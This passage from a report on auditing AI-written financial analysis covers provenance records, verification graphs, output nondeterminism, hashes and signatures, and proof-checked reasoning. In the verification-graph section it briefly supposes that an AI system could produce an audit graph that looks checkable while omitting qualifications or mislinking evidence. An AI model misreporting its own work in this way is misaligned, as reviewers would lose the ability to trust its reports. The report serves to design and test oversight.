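A folder of files doesn't tell a reviewer which document led to which sentence. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, published a general way to record such connections in W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013). It has three basic types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of a document.
- An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities.
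- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or running software, so the term is broader than "AI agent".

Standard relations connect them. Part of the record for the bank's sentence might look like this:

```
used(calculation, opex_2024)
used(calculation, opex_2025)
wasGeneratedBy(growth_rate, calculation)
wasDerivedFrom(sentence, growth_rate)
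wasAssociatedWith(calculation, ai_system)
actedOnBehalfOf(ai_system, credit_officer)
```

The last line records a delegation. Under the standard, the person who delegates work keeps some responsibility for the outcome, which fits the auditor's requirement that a named person answer for each claim. PROV can also treat a set of records as an entity, so a reviewer can find out who made them and when.

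The standard distinguishes use from derivation. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint while making the picture, but the picture does not derive from it. Similarly, software can record with certainty that ten passages were in a model's input, but that record doesn't show which of them shaped the sentence.

PROV also has no standard relation for "supports" or "contradicts", and *LLMography* (2026) points out that general provenance models don't specify how to represent prompts, corrections or human validation. Developers have to add these themselves. *PROV-AGENT* (2025), for example, extends the standard to cover the prompts, responses and decisions of AI agents.

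### The verification graph

In November 2026, Qian and Ge proposed a verification graph for checking AI-written work. It has six parts, written A = (C, E, L, D, P, M).

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| C | Claims | Expenses were $4.0 million in 2024; they were $4.5 million in 2025; they rose 12.5% |
| E | Pieces of evidence | A table row from the 2024 report, a paragraph from the 2025 report, the calculator's result |
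| L | Links between claims and evidence | The table row supports the 2024 figure |
| D | Dependencies between claims | The 12.5% depends on both yearly figures |
| P | Process traces | The searches, tool calls and settings |
| M | Costs of verification | Two minutes to compare the rows with the reports |

A link can mark evidence as supporting a claim, contradicting it, giving context or superseding earlier evidence. Recording what each figure depends on is useful because two correct figures can still make a bad comparison. In Qian and Ge's example, an AI system reports that a new method scored 58.1 on a mathematics test, up from 52.3. Both scores are genuine, but the lower one comes from an old version of the test. Rerunning the new method would take about 40 minutes of computing and only confirm the 58.1, while comparing the recorded test versions would expose the mistake in about three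 seconds (both times are illustrative).

The graph divides the work of verification into three costs. Representation cost is the effort of making the work checkable, for example by splitting it into claims and storing the evidence. Checking cost is the effort of running the checks. Trust cost is the effort of finding out how reliable those checks are, for example by testing an LLM judge on labelled examples. A vendor that advertises quick checks may have moved the work into one of the other two categories rather than reduced it.

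Qian and Ge describe a research agenda and have not built or tested a complete system. They warn that the AI system under review often produces the graph, so the graph may look easy to audit without being accurate. It might omit a qualification from a claim or link it to the wrong passage. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the links against the original report.

### A correct citation to an outdated figure

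In its 2025 accounts, the company restated its 2024 operating expenses from $4.0 million to $4.2 million because it had left out an invoice. The true rise was therefore (4.5 − 4.2) / 4.2, or 7.1%. The restated figure is in a table in the 2025 report, but the system used a paragraph that gave only the 2025 figure.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the link open the 2024 report? | Pass |
| Does the cited passage give $4.0 million? | Pass |
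| Does the calculation give 12.5%? | Pass |
| Does the saved document match its hash? | Pass |
| Does the logged search return the same passage again? | Pass, if the index is unchanged |
| Do both figures come from the latest report that covers both years? | Fail |
| Does any later document give a different figure for 2024? | Fail: $4.2 million |

The first five checks compare the sentence with material the system had already chosen, so they can't reveal that the figure was outdated. An LLM judge given only the sentence and the two passages would also pass the sentence.

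The recorded versions and dates reveal the error because they show that the two figures come from reports published a year apart, although the newer one covers both years. A program could flag every growth rate with this pattern, and a reviewer could then open the saved 2025 report and find the $4.2 million. If the bank had kept only the passages it cited, the reviewer would have to find the report again.

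Now suppose the company restates the figure in June, two months after the bank's report. No document in the bank's file contains the new figure, and the dates show that the sentence was correct given the information available at the time. Someone has to look for new filings to learn that the sentence is now out of date.

PROV helps once someone has found the restatement. The bank can record the new figure as a revision of the old one and mark the old one as invalid from June. An invalid entity may still exist, as in W3C's example of a voucher for an offer that has expired. Software can then follow the derivation links forward from the old figure and list every sentence that depends on it. A supersession link in the verification graph would serve the same purpose.

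### Replaying, recomputing and regenerating

People use "reproducible" for several different things, and a bank that promises reproducible reports should specify which it means.

| | Replaying the log | Recomputing the figure | Regenerating the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | A reviewer reads the saved inputs and outputs in order | Software runs the saved code on the saved data | The system receives the same request again |
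| Expected result | Exactly what happened the first time | 12.5% every time | Probably different wording, and perhaps different sources |
| Main use | Finding results that the model misreported | Finding errors in the arithmetic | Finding out how much the report depends on chance |
| Would it reveal the restatement? | Only if the reviewer compares the dates | No | Possibly, if a new search finds the restated figure |

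Auditors usually mean recomputing when they speak of reperformance. Some calculations need an agreed tolerance, because different software rounds differently. When Eigner and colleagues compare statistics from Python and R, they allow a relative difference of one part in a million for results from a direct formula and one part in ten thousand for results reached by repeated approximation.

### Why the same prompt can give different text

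A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Even at temperature zero, when the program always picks the token with the highest score, the same prompt often gives different text on different runs.

The cause is rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. Ordinary software calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is too small to register next to such a large number, but it calculates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server that runs a language model handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which it adds numbers. The token scores therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may differ.

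Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which the company asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company used software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

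That software is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers. *GYROval* (2026) reports that speed falls by roughly a third and that commercial services don't guarantee identical output. Output can also vary because vendors may update a model without notice or replace the low-level software that runs it, and customers can't control either change (*Belief-State Engine*, 2026).

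*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these numerical differences significantly affect tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, but have a negligible effect on those with probabilities near 0 or 1. A figure that the model copies from a clear passage should therefore be more stable than the wording around it.

For an audit file, it is simplest to save the original output rather than rely on reproducing it later. Reproducing the output exactly would not make it more accurate.

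### Repeated research runs

Deep research systems vary far more because they also choose what to search for and read. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, published in October, gave Google's system the same open-ended question about cybersecurity ten times on one day in April. They compared every pair of reports with a measure called Jaccard similarity:

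J(A, B) = items in both reports / distinct items in either report

The result is 1 if the two reports share all their items and 0 if they share none. The median was 0.12 for the names of organisations, products, techniques and so on, and just over 0.01 for cited web addresses. A typical report cited 79 addresses, so two reports of that size would share only about two.

The overlap was greatest for hacker groups and countries, of which there are relatively few, and close to zero for security products and techniques. New names of most kinds kept appearing through the tenth report, so one report was far from a complete survey.

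The researchers tested only one system on one broad question, so the numbers may not apply to a narrow request such as a company's operating expenses. Different addresses can also lead to equally good evidence for the same claim. The researchers could not tell how much of the variation came from the search and how much from the writing, and they did not fully check the language models that extracted and matched the names.

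Still, a reviewer who reruns such a system can't expect to get the same sources. If the second report uses different ones, they are a good place to look for evidence that the first report missed, but the difference alone doesn't prove that the first report was wrong.

### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. With SHA-256, a common standard, identical files always give the same string, and in practice any change gives a different one. If the bank recorded the hash of the 2024 report in April, a reviewer can hash the saved copy and confirm that it is the same file.

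A hash can't replace the copy, because nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash. Trivial changes to a document also alter its hash. For example, a web page that displays today's date has a new hash every day, so it helps to hash the extracted text as well as the original page.

Anyone who can edit a file can also calculate a new hash for it. A digital signature makes the edit harder to hide. The signer signs the record with a secret key, and others can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the record hasn't changed since someone with the secret key signed it. If the bank holds the key, however, it could alter its log and sign it again with a false date. An independent service that records the hash at the time of signing would prevent this.

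*Policy-Governed RAG* (Le Ray, 2025) shows how such tools might fit into a retrieval system. Each collection of documents has a list of approved items, with a hash for each version. Software builds a Merkle tree by hashing the items in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains for the whole collection. To prove that a document was in a collection of 65,536, the system needs only 16 other hashes, because 65,536 is 2¹⁶.

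The system would release an answer only if it had at least two independent supporting passages and had detected no contradictions. Each answer would come with a signed receipt that includes a hash of the answer, the version of the rules, the smallest set of passages that still satisfies those rules, and the results of the checks. An auditor could verify the receipt offline.

Such a receipt is evidence of what the system checked, and Le Ray does not claim that it proves the sources true. A receipt for the 12.5% sentence would be valid if the 2024 report was still on the approved list. The design checks the dates for which a document applies, but this would help only if someone had entered an end date for the original accounts.

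A signed record can also be incomplete. The bank could run its system ten times and keep only the most favourable report, which would still have a valid signature. To detect this, an auditor would need a log that numbers every run when it starts, before anyone knows the result.

Le Ray's proposal is a design that nobody has deployed or tested, and its figures, such as 20% fewer confident errors, are targets. Its default rule that no single publisher may supply more than half of the supporting passages also seems unsuitable for company accounts. Both figures in the bank's sentence come from the company's own reports, as they should, so the system would decline to answer unless the bank changed the rule.

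This kind of protection seems rare so far. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that few of the works they surveyed reported records that would reveal tampering.

### Proofs that start from the data

A signature leaves open whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, presented in July, uses a proof checker to test this. The system, EG-VAR, relies on Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. It works as follows:

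1. A language model translates the question into a formal statement in Lean.
2. The model requests data, such as the value of a cell in a table. Ordinary software runs the request and records the result as a fact that the proof may use. The model can't add such facts itself.
3. Rules written for that table connect its cells to claims about the world. For example, a rule might state that the cell in the row "Operating expenses" and the column "2024" gives the company's expenses for that year.
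4. The model proposes an answer and a proof.
5. If the kernel accepts the proof, the system marks the answer "verified". If not, the model can try again, and the system abstains if it runs out of attempts.

An auditor can recheck the saved proof in Lean without the language model. The table gives results for 120 questions about single tables, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model.

| Method | Correct |
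|---|---|
| Model with the table but no tools | 89.2% |
| Model with tools | 94.2% |
| Model with tools selected for each table | 95.0% |
| EG-VAR with formal statements written in advance | 100% |
| EG-VAR when the model writes the formal statement | 84.2% |

The system got a perfect score when somebody had already translated the questions correctly. In ordinary use, the model has to translate them itself, and the system then got fewer answers right than the same model with tools alone. With the larger Claude Opus, the system got 87.5% right.

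Many of the other outcomes were not wrong answers. With Sonnet, the system abstained or gave up on 6.7% of the questions. Ren classed another 4.2% as ambiguous and attributed 1.7% to errors in the test. In the remaining 3.3%, the model translated the question into the wrong formal statement. An auditor may well prefer this system to one that is 95% accurate but never abstains, but with 3.3% of questions mistranslated, a "verified" label still needs review.

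EG-VAR was more clearly useful when Ren changed values in the tables to contradict what the models had learned. Sonnet followed the altered tables in all 40 cases with EG-VAR and in 34 with tools alone. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 followed them in all 40 cases with tools alone, so the proof checker did not improve its score on this test.

The guarantee depends on several things the proof can't check, including the Lean kernel, the system's basic definitions, the software that fetches the data and the rules that give each cell its meaning. An automated pipeline of language models wrote those rules for the test, and a mistake in one could lead to a valid proof of a false claim. The data also has to be right, because EG-VAR could correctly derive a rise of 12.5% from $4.0 million and $4.5 million even if those figures were wrong.

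### When the proof is of a different claim

Mathematicians have the same difficulty with translation. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a correct theorem with a faulty proof and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The proof factorised x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a Lean proof with the correct factors, which Lean accepted even though the written proof was still wrong.

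They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the written paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. Lean has checked the theorem, so this mismatch doesn't cast doubt on it, but the check doesn't establish the estimate as written in the paper.

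Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text. Their result concerns the worst case, and most sentences in a company report are much simpler, but simple sentences can be ambiguous too. Eigner and colleagues checked the claim that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ, for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The exact value is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so their system split the claim into two readings. It disproved the one in which 0.37 is exact and proved the one in which it is rounded. A person then has to choose between them. This was only a demonstration, and they have not measured how often their method finds such problems.

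They also have the system translate each piece of code literally back into a sentence, so that a person can compare it with the original claim. For the bank's calculation, the sentence might be "Operating expenses of $4.5 million in 2025 are 12.5% higher than the $4.0 million in the 2024 annual report." Someone who knew about the restatement would notice the problem at once.

The bank's sentence can also be read in two ways. Expenses rose 12.5% from the figure the company first reported for 2024, and 7.1% from the restated figure. Both calculations are correct, but a lender who wants to know how fast costs are growing needs the 7.1%.
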